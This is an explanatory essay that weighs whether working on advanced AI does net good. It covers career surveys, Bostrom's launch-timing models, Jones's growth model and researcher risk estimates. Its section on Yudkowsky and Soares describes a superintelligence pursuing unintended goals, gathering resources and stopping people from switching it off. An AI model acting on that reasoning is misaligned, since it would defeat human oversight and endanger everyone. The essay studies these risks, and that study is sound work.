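# Does working on advanced AI do more harm than good? The premises behind the verdict

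## The question and the parts of an answer

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that matches or beats skilled humans at nearly all intellectual work. Many researchers expect large benefits from it, and some of them also think it could lead to human extinction. Anyone with the skills to work on it therefore has to decide whether taking such a job would leave the world better or worse off. People who know the field well give opposite answers, even when they agree that the danger is serious.

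The fullest record of that disagreement is *Anonymous advice*, a survey by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good with their work. Knowing that views varied, the organisation asked the 22 people it thought best informed whether someone who wants to reduce the risk from AI should be open to roles that make AI systems more capable. Eleven replied, and 80,000 Hours published their answers anonymously and almost unedited. One respondent judged capabilities work at a large lab "probably a net positive", provided the employee builds good faith between that lab, its rivals and the public. Another said that people must not publish or show off advances in capabilities until there is a plan for surviving AGI, and that they should go without work rather than contribute to the destruction of humanity.

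The survey first appeared in October 2022, with ten answers. The *EA & LW Forums Weekly Summary (10 − 16 Oct 22′)* (2022), a digest of posts from two online forums where people discuss AI risk, sorted them into two that mostly said yes, four that said it depends, three that mostly said no and one firm no. These categories are the summariser's, since the respondents answered in prose. The proportions are also weak evidence of what AI researchers at large think, because 80,000 Hours picked people for the spread of their views, half of them did not reply, and the first ten answers came before the release of ChatGPT. The survey is better evidence of the reasons that informed people give.

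80,000 Hours itself has not taken a side. Its career review, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), draws on this survey and two later ones, and its recommendation is "it's complicated". The review advises against most jobs at these companies unless the applicant greatly trusts the company's leadership, but it ranks some safety and security jobs there among the most valuable anywhere. When announcing a revised version in an August 2024 forum post, 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) wrote that events of the intervening year had made them more concerned about working for such companies, though they still thought some people should.

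### Terms

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of the day. 80,000 Hours counted OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic as the leaders in the summer of 2024. Capabilities research is work whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more. Safety research is work whose main effect is to make them less likely to cause serious harm, including by pursuing goals nobody intended. Much research does both. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings to shape a model's behaviour, made models easier to control and also more useful, and so arguably sped up the whole field.

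An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of the value humanity's future could have had. A person's timelines are their probabilities for when AGI will arrive, so someone with short timelines expects it soon.

People define AGI differently, and their definitions affect when they expect it to arrive. *What Are the Real Questions in AI?*, an essay on why people in AI debates talk past each other, quotes two definitions. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mean a general system that can automate most economically valuable tasks, and they expect progress towards it to take decades. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who has written that AGI is on course for 2027, describes something like a remote worker whom a company could hire like any new employee. The essay notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's bar may keep rising, because people displaced by AI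 move into the jobs that are hardest to automate. The different definitions may therefore explain part of the difference between the two forecasts.

### An accounting of one person's effect

Two of the survey's respondents reasoned in months. One said that their advice would probably change if they became confident that advancing capabilities by a month did much more harm than advancing alignment research by a month did good (alignment research is the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend). The other thought that an employee who hit on an insight that would bring AGI six months closer should probably not reveal it to their employer. Reasoning of this kind fits a simple sum:

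**Net effect** = (months by which the person brings AGI forward × value of one month's earlier arrival) + (change in the chance that AGI goes well × what is at stake) + (ordinary effects of the work before AGI)

Each of the three parts is a counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens if the person does the work and what would happen otherwise. If the lab would have hired someone almost as good, only the difference between the two candidates counts.

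**Timing.** Suppose an engineer finds a way to train large models with 10% less computing power. If computing power was limiting the labs' progress, AGI arrives a little earlier, perhaps by a day. Whether this is good or bad depends mostly on the value of a month, which is how much the risk of catastrophe falls for each month AGI is delayed. If that value is positive, earlier arrival adds risk, which has to be weighed against the benefits of having AGI sooner, such as cures that reach patients a day earlier.

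A month of delay can also have negative value. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that delay gives people more time to work on alignment but also leaves them exposed for longer to other dangers, such as those from synthetic biology. He notes that a superintelligence (an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) might remove these dangers. His rule is that delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other existential risks combined, and tends to raise it if the risk from AI is relatively low.

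*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) puts a similar comparison into mathematics for a single lab. Its basic quantity is the hazard λ, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that it has not happened yet. Part of the hazard comes from being at the level of capability the lab has already reached (state hazard), and part comes from advancing to a higher level (step hazard). Added up from a date *t* to the end of the period at *T*, the hazard still ahead of the lab is

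A(t) = ∫ₜᵀ λ(u) du.

If the lab pauses, the step hazard stops. What remains is the hazard of standing still,

w(t) = h(F(t)) · e^(−S(t)),

where h(F(t)) is the state hazard at the present capability F, and the exponential factor shrinks it as the protection S grows. A short pause adds roughly w(t) times its length to the lab's exposure. In return, the safety research done during the pause makes later development less dangerous. A month of delay is worth taking when the hazard it removes from the road ahead exceeds the hazard it adds by waiting.

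That comparison isolates the effect of time only if the lab then resumes exactly the path it would have followed, at the same pace and with the same share of effort on safety. This assumption fails when computing power is growing, because a lab that has waited restarts with more of it. The two works also cover different risks of waiting. The hazard w(t) comes from AI that the lab has already built, whereas McAleese considers dangers from other technologies. A full estimate of the value of a month would have to include both.

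A person can change **the chance that AGI goes well** without changing when it arrives. For example, a security engineer might stop thieves from copying a dangerous model, or a tester might find a serious fault before release. The difference in value between AGI going well and going badly is large enough that even very small changes in probability matter. If going badly means that all eight billion people now alive die, an employee who raises the chance of a good outcome by one in 100,000 saves 80,000 of those lives in expectation, which is the average across outcomes weighted by their probability. Someone who also counts future generations would put the figure much higher.

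If the employee helps a careless lab overtake a careful one, that harm also counts here, as a negative change in the odds. Work done years later counts too. An engineer who learns the trade on a capabilities team and then moves into safety research may have most of their effect on the odds after leaving the job in question. A change in the odds that happens only because AGI arrives earlier or later belongs under timing, so that it isn't counted twice.

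**Ordinary effects** are what the work does before AGI. They include benefits, such as better translation and software that reads medical scans, and harms, such as fraud and lost jobs. If AGI never arrives, these are the only effects to weigh.

### Four combinations of premises

Much of the public argument depends on whether AGI is near and whether it would be good. In the table, "soon" means within about ten years and "distant" means several decades away or more. AGI is "good on balance" if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms. The job in question is capabilities research at a frontier lab.

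| | AGI good on balance | AGI bad on balance |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI soon** | Take the job: it brings a large benefit closer. | Refuse it, or do safety research instead: it brings a large harm closer. |
| **AGI distant** | Judge the job mainly by its ordinary effects, with a small bonus for progress towards AGI. | Judge the job mainly by its ordinary effects, with a small penalty for progress towards AGI. |

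The engineer with the cheaper training method shows how the same job can do net good or net harm. Suppose that hospitals also use the method, in software that saves 500 lives, and that AGI is bad on balance. (All the figures here are invented.) If AGI is close, each month of delay might lower the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, which would save eight million lives in expectation. Bringing AGI forward by a day would then cause about 270,000 deaths in expectation, far more than the 500 the software prevents.

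If AGI is instead several decades away, other researchers will have rediscovered or replaced the method long before it matters, so it brings AGI forward by perhaps an hour. Each month of delay also matters less when so much time remains for safety research, so we assume it lowers the risk by only a thousandth of a percentage point, or 80,000 lives. Bringing AGI forward by an hour then loses about 110 lives, while the hospital software saves 500, for a net saving of about 390.

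The loss if AGI is near is almost 700 times the gain if it is distant, so an engineer who is unsure of the date would have to put the odds of early AGI below about one in 700 before the job looked worthwhile. Thinking that AGI is probably far away is therefore not enough to put a person in the bottom row. Other figures would give a different threshold, but the loss will usually be much larger than the gain, because only in the near case is a sizeable change in timing weighed against the lives of everyone on Earth.

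The table is also misleading because it leaves out whether waiting improves the outcome. Suppose someone believes that AGI built today would have a 90 per cent chance of going well, and would accept those odds if the alternative were never having AGI. She belongs in the top left cell, where the advice is to take the job. But if she also believes that ten more years of safety research would raise the chance to 95 per cent, she should want AGI later and has a reason to turn the job down, unless the loss from ten years without AGI would outweigh the gain of five percentage points.

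This combination of views is common among people who worry about AI. 80,000 Hours thinks that powerful AI could do a great deal of good, but considers it a reasonable rule of thumb to avoid work that mainly speeds up its arrival while nobody knows how to build it safely. Conversely, a person might expect AGI to do more harm than good, consider it unavoidable, and prefer it early because a later arrival would be more sudden, given the computing power accumulated by then. Whether AGI is good and whether it is better early are therefore separate premises. The table omits the second, which the timing part of the sum depends on.

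### Premises as axioms

Here we call such premises axioms, meaning beliefs that a person reasons from and did not derive from evidence that both sides accept. An axiom can be a factual claim, such as "AGI will arrive within ten years", which everyone will be able to check in ten years. It can also be a moral view, such as "Only people who exist now, or will exist anyway, count", which no observation will confirm or refute. A person who starts from either kind of axiom will reach conclusions that look perverse to someone who does not share it.

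*What Are the Real Questions in AI?* argues that most of the important premises are factual, even where the dispute sounds like one about values. Its main example is a pair of forecasts from 2023. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave a 15 per cent chance that by 2030 an AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures all of the sun's energy output. The economist Tyler Cowen guessed that advanced AI would add between a quarter and half a percentage point to annual growth in the United States. People with such different expectations will find each other's policies baffling, whatever their values.

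The essay's diagnosis fits disagreements between people who expect enormous change and people who do not. It does less to explain why respondents to the 80,000 Hours survey disagreed about working on advanced AI, since nearly all of them took the danger from AGI seriously. Two of them agreed that speeding up capabilities is bad. One thought that a single engineer or researcher usually adds so little speed that the job's other benefits can easily outweigh the harm. The other thought that top researchers individually account for large amounts of total progress, and urged talented people to be very careful before joining in. For these two, the crux, meaning the question whose answer would change their view of the larger one, is how many months one person can speed up progress by.

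## Whether AGI is worth having

The claim that AGI is good on balance depends on premises about how likely a catastrophe is, how large the benefits would be without one, whose welfare counts, and whether a benefit in the distant future matters as much as the same benefit today. The simplest way to separate these premises is to compare launching AGI now with never having it, leaving aside the option of waiting.

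People who want AGI usually start from what happens without it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day, about 62 million a year, and that everyone now alive is on course to die too. He expects that superintelligence could cure all diseases, reverse ageing, and help people avoid wars and counter engineered pandemics. Bostrom is a philosopher best known for warning about existential risk, but here he argues for accepting a large one.

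Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation offered to a patient with severe heart disease. The surgery may kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will probably die within months. He rejects other writers' comparison to Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play is safe.

### The go/no-go model

Bostrom's simplest model has one decision, to launch superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, he gives the average person 40 more years of life, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Writing *x* for the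 chance of failure, a launch raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent.

The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁) / (q₁ · m₀).

Here m₀ is the yearly hazard of death before AGI (1/40, or 2.5 per cent) and m₁ is the hazard after a successful launch (1/1,400). The weights q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. With a constant hazard *m*, remaining life expectancy is 1/*m* years, so the fraction is quality-adjusted life expectancy without AGI divided by quality-adjusted life expectancy after a success. In the basic case it is 40/1,400, or 1/35, so any launch with more than a 1 in 35 chance of success raises life expectancy.

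The result depends mostly on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence did not change ageing and raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the fraction would be 40/60 and the threshold would fall to about 33 per cent.

### Testing the benefit and the discount rate

The basic model gives a year of life in the 31st century the same weight as next year. Many people care less about what is further away, and economists represent this with a discount rate ρ. Bostrom applies discounting only in his later models, which deal with when to launch, but the formula in his appendix also covers the simpler choice. The discount rate is added to both hazards, which makes the condition

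x < 1 − q₀(m₁ + ρ) / q₁(m₀ + ρ).

The undiscounted figures in this table are Bostrom's, and the others follow from the formula.

| What a successful launch brings | Highest risk, no discounting | Highest risk, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 more years, same quality of life | 97.1% | 44.2% |
| 1,400 more years, twice the quality | 98.6% | 72.1% |
| 60 more years, same quality | 33.3% | 15.2% |
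| 60 more years, twice the quality | 66.7% | 57.6% |

A 3 per cent discount rate more than halves the headline threshold, because most of the 1,400 years are so far away that they count for almost nothing once discounted. Better quality of life offsets much of this reduction, since people would enjoy it from the start.

Discounting also makes the answer more sensitive to what medicine could achieve without AGI. If ordinary research raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 200, the undiscounted threshold would still be 86 per cent, but with the 3 per cent discount rate it would fall from 44 per cent to 12. Several readers complained that Bostrom never estimates the chance of such progress, and he replied that it would be welcome but has so far been slow.

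People may also value extra years less the more of them they already have. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them on the spot. His later models therefore calculate the value of a life by raising its discounted, quality-adjusted length to the power 0.74, a typical figure from health economics. When life after AGI is twice as good and the discount rate is 3 per cent, this lowers the threshold from 72 to 61 per cent.

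That is mild caution. Someone with those preferences would refuse the coin flip, but would still accept a 40 per cent risk of immediate death in return for a doubled lifespan. Someone who would accept at most a 7 per cent risk for the same gain has an exponent of about 0.1, and their threshold is 30 per cent instead of 97, even without discounting.

Averages also don't show who benefits. One reader suggested that only billionaires, some 3,000 people, might get the long lives. Average life expectancy would then rise by about five hours, and the threshold would fall to roughly one in 80,000. If a tenth of humanity got the long lives, the threshold would be 77 per cent, but the other nine-tenths would be risking their lives for somebody else's benefit.

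Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from a launch and the least to lose, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off should favour AGI more strongly. This is a serious point against comfortable people who would rather not take the risk, but it assumes that the treatments reach those who need them, and Bostrom leaves most questions about access outside his paper.

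### Whether the threshold is an acceptable risk

A reader of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that a launch with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone may raise life expectancy and still be wrong. A footnote in the paper allows *x* to stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. In the model, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is therefore equivalent to killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, but the reader argued that anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should prefer it to the first, because the survivors could have descendants.

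Bostrom answered that the model shows only that, under its stated assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at any risk up to 97 per cent. It was never meant to show that such a risk is acceptable, and it leaves out fairness and the diminishing value of extra years. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, even when the expected numbers are the same. The lottery would also leave survivors and victims with radically unequal lives.

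This answer is right about the logic of the model. But the reader's interpretation was natural, since the paper labels its thresholds "Acceptable AI-risk" and its abstract describes high probabilities of catastrophe as "often worth accepting". The reader also replied that the later models have the same problem at lower levels of risk. The reader calculated that if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the launch date that maximises life expectancy still carries a 32 per cent chance of killing everyone.

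In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's whole approach because it measures people's well-being and neglects what they want. He thinks that most people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, would not even say 1 per cent. He also thinks that nobody should take such a risk without informed consent, and suggests that, at the least, a solid majority of the world's population should agree to it.

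Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that an analysis of the trade-offs can help whoever makes the decision, as a surgeon's figures help a patient. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the calculation doesn't replace consent, and a few companies could make the choice about AGI for everyone else.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

Bostrom's model takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. An impersonal view also counts the welfare of people whose existence depends on our choices. Bostrom has said that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth, and that he studied it as one part of a more complex position.

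His own *Astronomical Waste* (2003) is the best-known treatment of the impersonal case. It begins with what looks like an argument for haste. Stars are burning energy that could support an enormous number of lives, so every year in which humanity fails to settle other star systems loses an enormous number of possible people. But those systems will last for billions of years. A delay of a few years therefore loses only a tiny fraction of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. (One per cent of a billion-year future is ten million years.)

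The go/no-go model can be extended to show how the two views connect. Suppose each living person gives humanity's future the same weight as *L* extra years of their own life. An AI catastrophe destroys that future, and we assume for the moment that humanity survives if nobody builds AGI. Launching is then worthwhile if

(1 − x)(1,400 + L) > 40 + L, or x < 1,360 / (1,400 + L).

If people value the future of humanity as much as their own remaining 40 years, the threshold falls only from 97 per cent to 94. But on an impersonal view, *L* is very large. If the future would hold 1,000 lives of 70 years for each person now alive, *L* is 70,000 and the threshold is below 2 per cent. The futures described in *Astronomical Waste* are many orders of magnitude larger, so the acceptable risk is almost zero.

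This holds only if humanity would be safe without AGI. If there is a chance *b* that some other disaster would destroy the same future, and a successful AGI would prevent it, the threshold approaches *b* for very large *L*. Someone who takes the impersonal view should then prefer AGI to never having it if AI is less dangerous than all the other disasters it would prevent, taken together. The comparison resembles McAleese's rule for delay, except that waiting gives safety research time to lower *x*. Such a person therefore rarely has "never" in mind as the alternative.

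The person-affecting and impersonal views are both hard to accept in their pure forms. One critic of Bostrom's paper observed that, on person-affecting reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked the survival of the species for a slim chance of immortality. If they had, we would probably not be here. A supporter of the paper replied that the impersonal view gives negligible weight to the billions of people alive today, based on speculation about what might happen in millions of years.

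Both sides also claim to speak for ordinary people. The critic pointed out that governments plan decades ahead for the climate and centuries ahead for nuclear waste, and Häggström likewise cites his own concern for future generations. The supporter cited falling birth rates and *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a 2019 study by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber. Most members of the public they surveyed wanted to prevent human extinction but did not find it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that humanity could recover from. More people found it uniquely bad when prompted to think about the long-term consequences. This suggests that most people have no settled view on the premise that changes the threshold most.

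### Growth and the value of more money

Economic growth is the other large benefit people expect from AGI. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies growth, asks in *The AI Dilemma* (2024) how much risk of extinction it would justify. In his first model, a planner chooses how many years to use AI that makes consumption grow at a rate *g* but carries a chance δ of extinction each year.

Suppose *g* is 10 per cent and δ is 1 per cent. One more year of AI makes people 10 per cent richer and puts 1 per cent of everything they have, including their lives, at risk. The trade is worth making as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times what a person consumes in a year. In general, the planner should stop when

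u(c) / (c · u′(c)) = g / δ,

where *c* is consumption, u(c) is the utility of a year lived at that level, and u′(c) is the utility of a little more consumption. The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts it at about six.

As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive relatively more, so the left-hand side rises. How fast it rises depends on the curvature of utility, γ. When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. At higher values, the benefit of extra consumption fades faster. The figures above give the following results.

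| Curvature γ | Consumption when AI stops | Years of AI use | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.6 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.3 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

A planner with logarithmic utility thus accepts a one in three chance of extinction, while one with a γ of 2 gives up the technology after less than five years. Both planners assume the same risk and the same growth from AI. With a γ of 2, utility also has an upper limit. Even unlimited wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is now, so it could not justify a single gamble with more than a one in seven chance of extinction.

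Longer life does not run into that ceiling in the same way, because halving the death rate doubles life expectancy and each added year is worth about as much as the last, unless people care less about extra years as such. The planner in Jones's model therefore tolerates far more risk when AI reduces mortality as well as raising growth. On Bostrom's formula, with equal quality of life and no discounting, halving the death rate is enough to justify a 50 per cent risk.

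For people who are already well off, this makes medicine a much stronger reason than economic growth to want AGI. People in poverty gain far more from growth than well-off people do, because the same increase in consumption is worth more to them. A model of average consumption cannot capture this difference.

### The view that disaster is nearly certain

Some opponents of AGI don't need any of these adjustments. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Engineers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI until it behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals into it. A system that behaves well in training may pursue quite different goals once it has more options.

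Whatever its goals, a superintelligence would have reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, a tendency researchers call instrumental convergence. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody would survive the first failure with a superintelligence to learn from it. They call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI and on research into better AI algorithms.

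If the risk is above 97 per cent, launching shortens life expectancy even in Bostrom's most favourable basic case. The conclusion therefore holds on the person-affecting view too, so a critic has to dispute the probability. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disputes it by questioning the method. In a passage Häggström quotes, he writes that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often "clean-sounding stories" turn out to be wrong.

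Häggström replies that Amodei should explain which step of the argument fails and why the error would favour humanity. This seems reasonable. Amodei's experience is a good reason to doubt that disaster is nearly certain, but most of the lower probabilities that remain possible are still high by any ordinary standard. Bostrom adds that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case the chance of losing control could be higher than the chance of extinction that his model uses.

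Bostrom also notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and perhaps with help from people genetically engineered for exceptional intelligence. So even the best-known opponents of building AGI may think it is worth having if someone learns to build it safely.

### Objections to an AGI that people can control

Even if the control problem were solved, some people would still worry about who controlled AGI. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, one reader feared that powerful people would align AI to themselves and use it to rule everyone else permanently. Another replied that there would be no economic reason to keep people in servitude once machines did everything better than humans. The first reader answered that powerful people also enjoy dominance for its own sake and have often acted on that desire.

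A less speculative version of the worry doesn't depend on cruelty. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues, argues that states and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, governments have less reason to listen to citizens, and citizens lose the means to make them listen. Even if each company or ministry that replaces people with AI is acting sensibly, people as a whole could end up with no influence over their future.

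Bostrom's formula leaves out this kind of outcome, because it assigns a positive quality to life after any successful launch. We can add it by supposing a chance *s* that people live for 1,400 years in conditions as bad as a good life is good. Even if nobody dies, launching then improves on the present only if

(1 − 2s) × 1,400 > 40,

so *s* must be below about 49 per cent. An AGI that could not possibly cause extinction would still be a bad bargain if lasting oppression were as likely as a good outcome. The longer lives that made the case for AGI so strong now count against it, because they also make the oppression last longer. A milder loss of influence, in which people live comfortably but decide nothing, would lower the benefit without making it negative.

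The size of the reduction depends on whether people value their standing for its own sake. One of Bostrom's critics mentioned the wish to live in a world one understands, and another reader pointed out that many people, religious or not, are repelled by the prospect of biological immortality and such a thorough change to society. Bostrom replied to the first that most people already can't explain the devices and institutions they rely on, and that AI could help them understand more. That may address the wish for understanding, but it is a weaker reply to someone who wants human effort and judgement to matter, because an AI that explained its decisions perfectly would still be making them.

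### What AI researchers expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports on a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, about 15 per cent of those contacted. For the main question on this subject, respondents assumed that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100 per cent probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

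About 68 per cent of the researchers surveyed thought good outcomes from AGI more likely than bad ones, but 48 per cent of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good one.

The survey also asked directly about extinction, in three versions that went to different respondents.

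| The respondent's probability that ... | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16% |
| human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 19% |
| future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 5% | 14% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the version of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more. The answers are also inconsistent, because the group asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave a higher median than the group asked about extinction from AI advances of any kind, which includes loss of control. The figures are therefore rough impressions rather than careful estimates. They are also three years old, and people interested in AI risk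 may have been more willing to respond.

Even so, the median answer, a 5 per cent risk, is far enough from most of the thresholds above to be informative. It is well below every figure in the table of Bostrom's thresholds, the lowest of which is 15 per cent, but more than twice the limit for someone who expects 1,000 future lives for each person now alive and thinks humanity would be safe without AGI. A researcher with typical beliefs about the danger could therefore reach either verdict, depending on whether they count future people and how dangerous they think the world would be without AGI.

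## Whether earlier arrival is better or worse

A person can want AGI but prefer that it arrive later. Similarly, a patient who has agreed to an operation may delay it while surgery improves, and how long to wait depends on how fast surgery is improving and how fast the disease is advancing. The calculation in which a launch raises life expectancy at any risk below 97 per cent leaves out delay, because it compares launching only with never having AGI. A researcher's work might bring AGI forward by a day, but one person can hardly decide whether it ever comes, so the effect on the date is usually what matters.

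### Waiting while people die

In the model Bostrom uses to study timing, waiting has one benefit and one cost. Safety research lowers the chance that a launch kills everyone, but people go on dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. If the risk today is p₀ and safety research removes a constant fraction of what remains each year, the risk after *t* years is

P(t) = p₀ · e^(−rt),

where *r* is the continuous rate of progress (about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year). The remaining life expectancy of someone alive today is then

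E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − P(t)) / m₁.

The first term is the life a person can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. The yearly death rates are the same as before, with m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

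P* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. The first year of waiting removes about five percentage points of risk. Each person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during that year, but the launch would have saved them only half the time, so the loss is about 1.25 points and waiting is clearly worthwhile. After 9.4 years the risk is down to 19 per cent. Another year would then remove only about two points and lose about as many, so that is the time to launch.

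Bostrom gives the best delay for a wide range of starting points, including these.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk starts at 5% | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

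Very slow and very fast progress on safety both favour an early launch. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, waiting a year removes half a point of risk, but the deaths during that year amount to a loss of 1.25 points. If it falls by 90 per cent a year, it is down to about 1 per cent after 1.7 years, and waiting longer would remove little more risk. For the same starting risk, Bostrom's formula gives the longest delay, a little under ten years, when the risk falls by 7 or 8 per cent a year.

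These figures are undiscounted. The next table keeps the starting risk at 50 per cent and adds Bostrom's other assumptions one at a time.

| Assumptions, each added to those above it | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% discount rate | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after AGI is twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
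| Extra years lose value as they accumulate | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

When safety research is fast, people with different attitudes to the future can agree on a delay of three or four years. When it is slow, the same differences lead some to favor an immediate launch and others a delay of 29 years. So a dispute that seems to be about patience or caution may depend on how fast safety research progresses.

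The short delays are probably too short, even for someone who accepts the rest of the model. Bostrom assumes a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, but the 62 million people who die each year are only about 0.8 per cent of the population, though the rate for people alive today will rise as they age. The best launch date depends on the death rate at that date. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and halves every year, using the present death rate lengthens the best delay from 3.9 years to about 5.6.

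Better medicine would justify an even longer wait. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90 per cent within five years, without AGI. A launch in 50 years might then make sense, because fewer people would die during that wait than now die in ten years.

One reader of Bostrom's paper wondered whether repeating the model's calculation every year would always yield the same three-year wait, so that the launch never happened. It would not, because the risk is lower each time. Bostrom's more realistic worry is that delay could be endless if the decision-makers are always healthy and have decades to live, since each new group would have its own reasons to wait.

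### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research is unlikely to advance at a constant rate. Bostrom expects moderate progress until AGI exists, because researchers can study only its precursors. Once they have AGI, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He therefore assumes very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out.

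If safety research follows this course, the best time to wait is just after AGI becomes possible and before anyone deploys it widely. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In his scenarios, the best pause is often a few months or a few years. In many of them, reaching AGI sooner than by default is also better, because people then benefit from the fast period earlier.

A pause also allows time for testing. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, and researchers test it each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30 per cent chance of causing catastrophe fails a test 30 per cent of the time. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system but can't reliably tell a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. They still help, because developers can launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if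 it keeps failing. This assumes that developers are willing to act on the results.

Hurrying towards AGI is a good plan only if the pause actually happens. Suppose the risk is 50 per cent now and falls by 10 per cent a year until AGI exists, and that a year of work on the finished system removes 70 per cent of whatever risk remains. With Bostrom's death rates, a person's remaining life expectancy is as follows. (The rates of progress are invented, and the calculation is not Bostrom's.)

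| | One-year pause before launch | No pause |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI becomes possible now** | 1,162 years | 700 years |
| **AGI becomes possible in five years** | 1,104 years | 875 years |

Having AGI five years sooner adds 58 years to life expectancy if a pause is certain, but takes away 175 years if there is no pause. Hurrying is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of a pause is above about 75 per cent.

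Following Bostrom's advice to be swift in reaching AGI and slow afterwards takes a lot of confidence in a pause that nobody has decided on yet. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead over rivals to take extra precautions. But he also writes that it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. A researcher who speeds up AGI today helps with the swift part of the advice but has little influence over the slow part.

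### Danger that builds up during development

Bostrom's model puts all the danger from AI at the moment of launch. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, spreads it over a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a companion paper by Gan, uses the same model. Its hazard at any moment is

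λ = [h(F) + k(F) · Ḟ] · e^(−S).

Capability *F* rises from 0 to 1 over the takeoff, at speed Ḟ. The state hazard h(F) comes from the system a lab already has and builds up with every month of use, while the step hazard k(F) comes from training a stronger system and builds up with every gain in capability. Safety knowledge *S* reduces both hazards in the same proportion, and adding 0.69 to *S* halves them.

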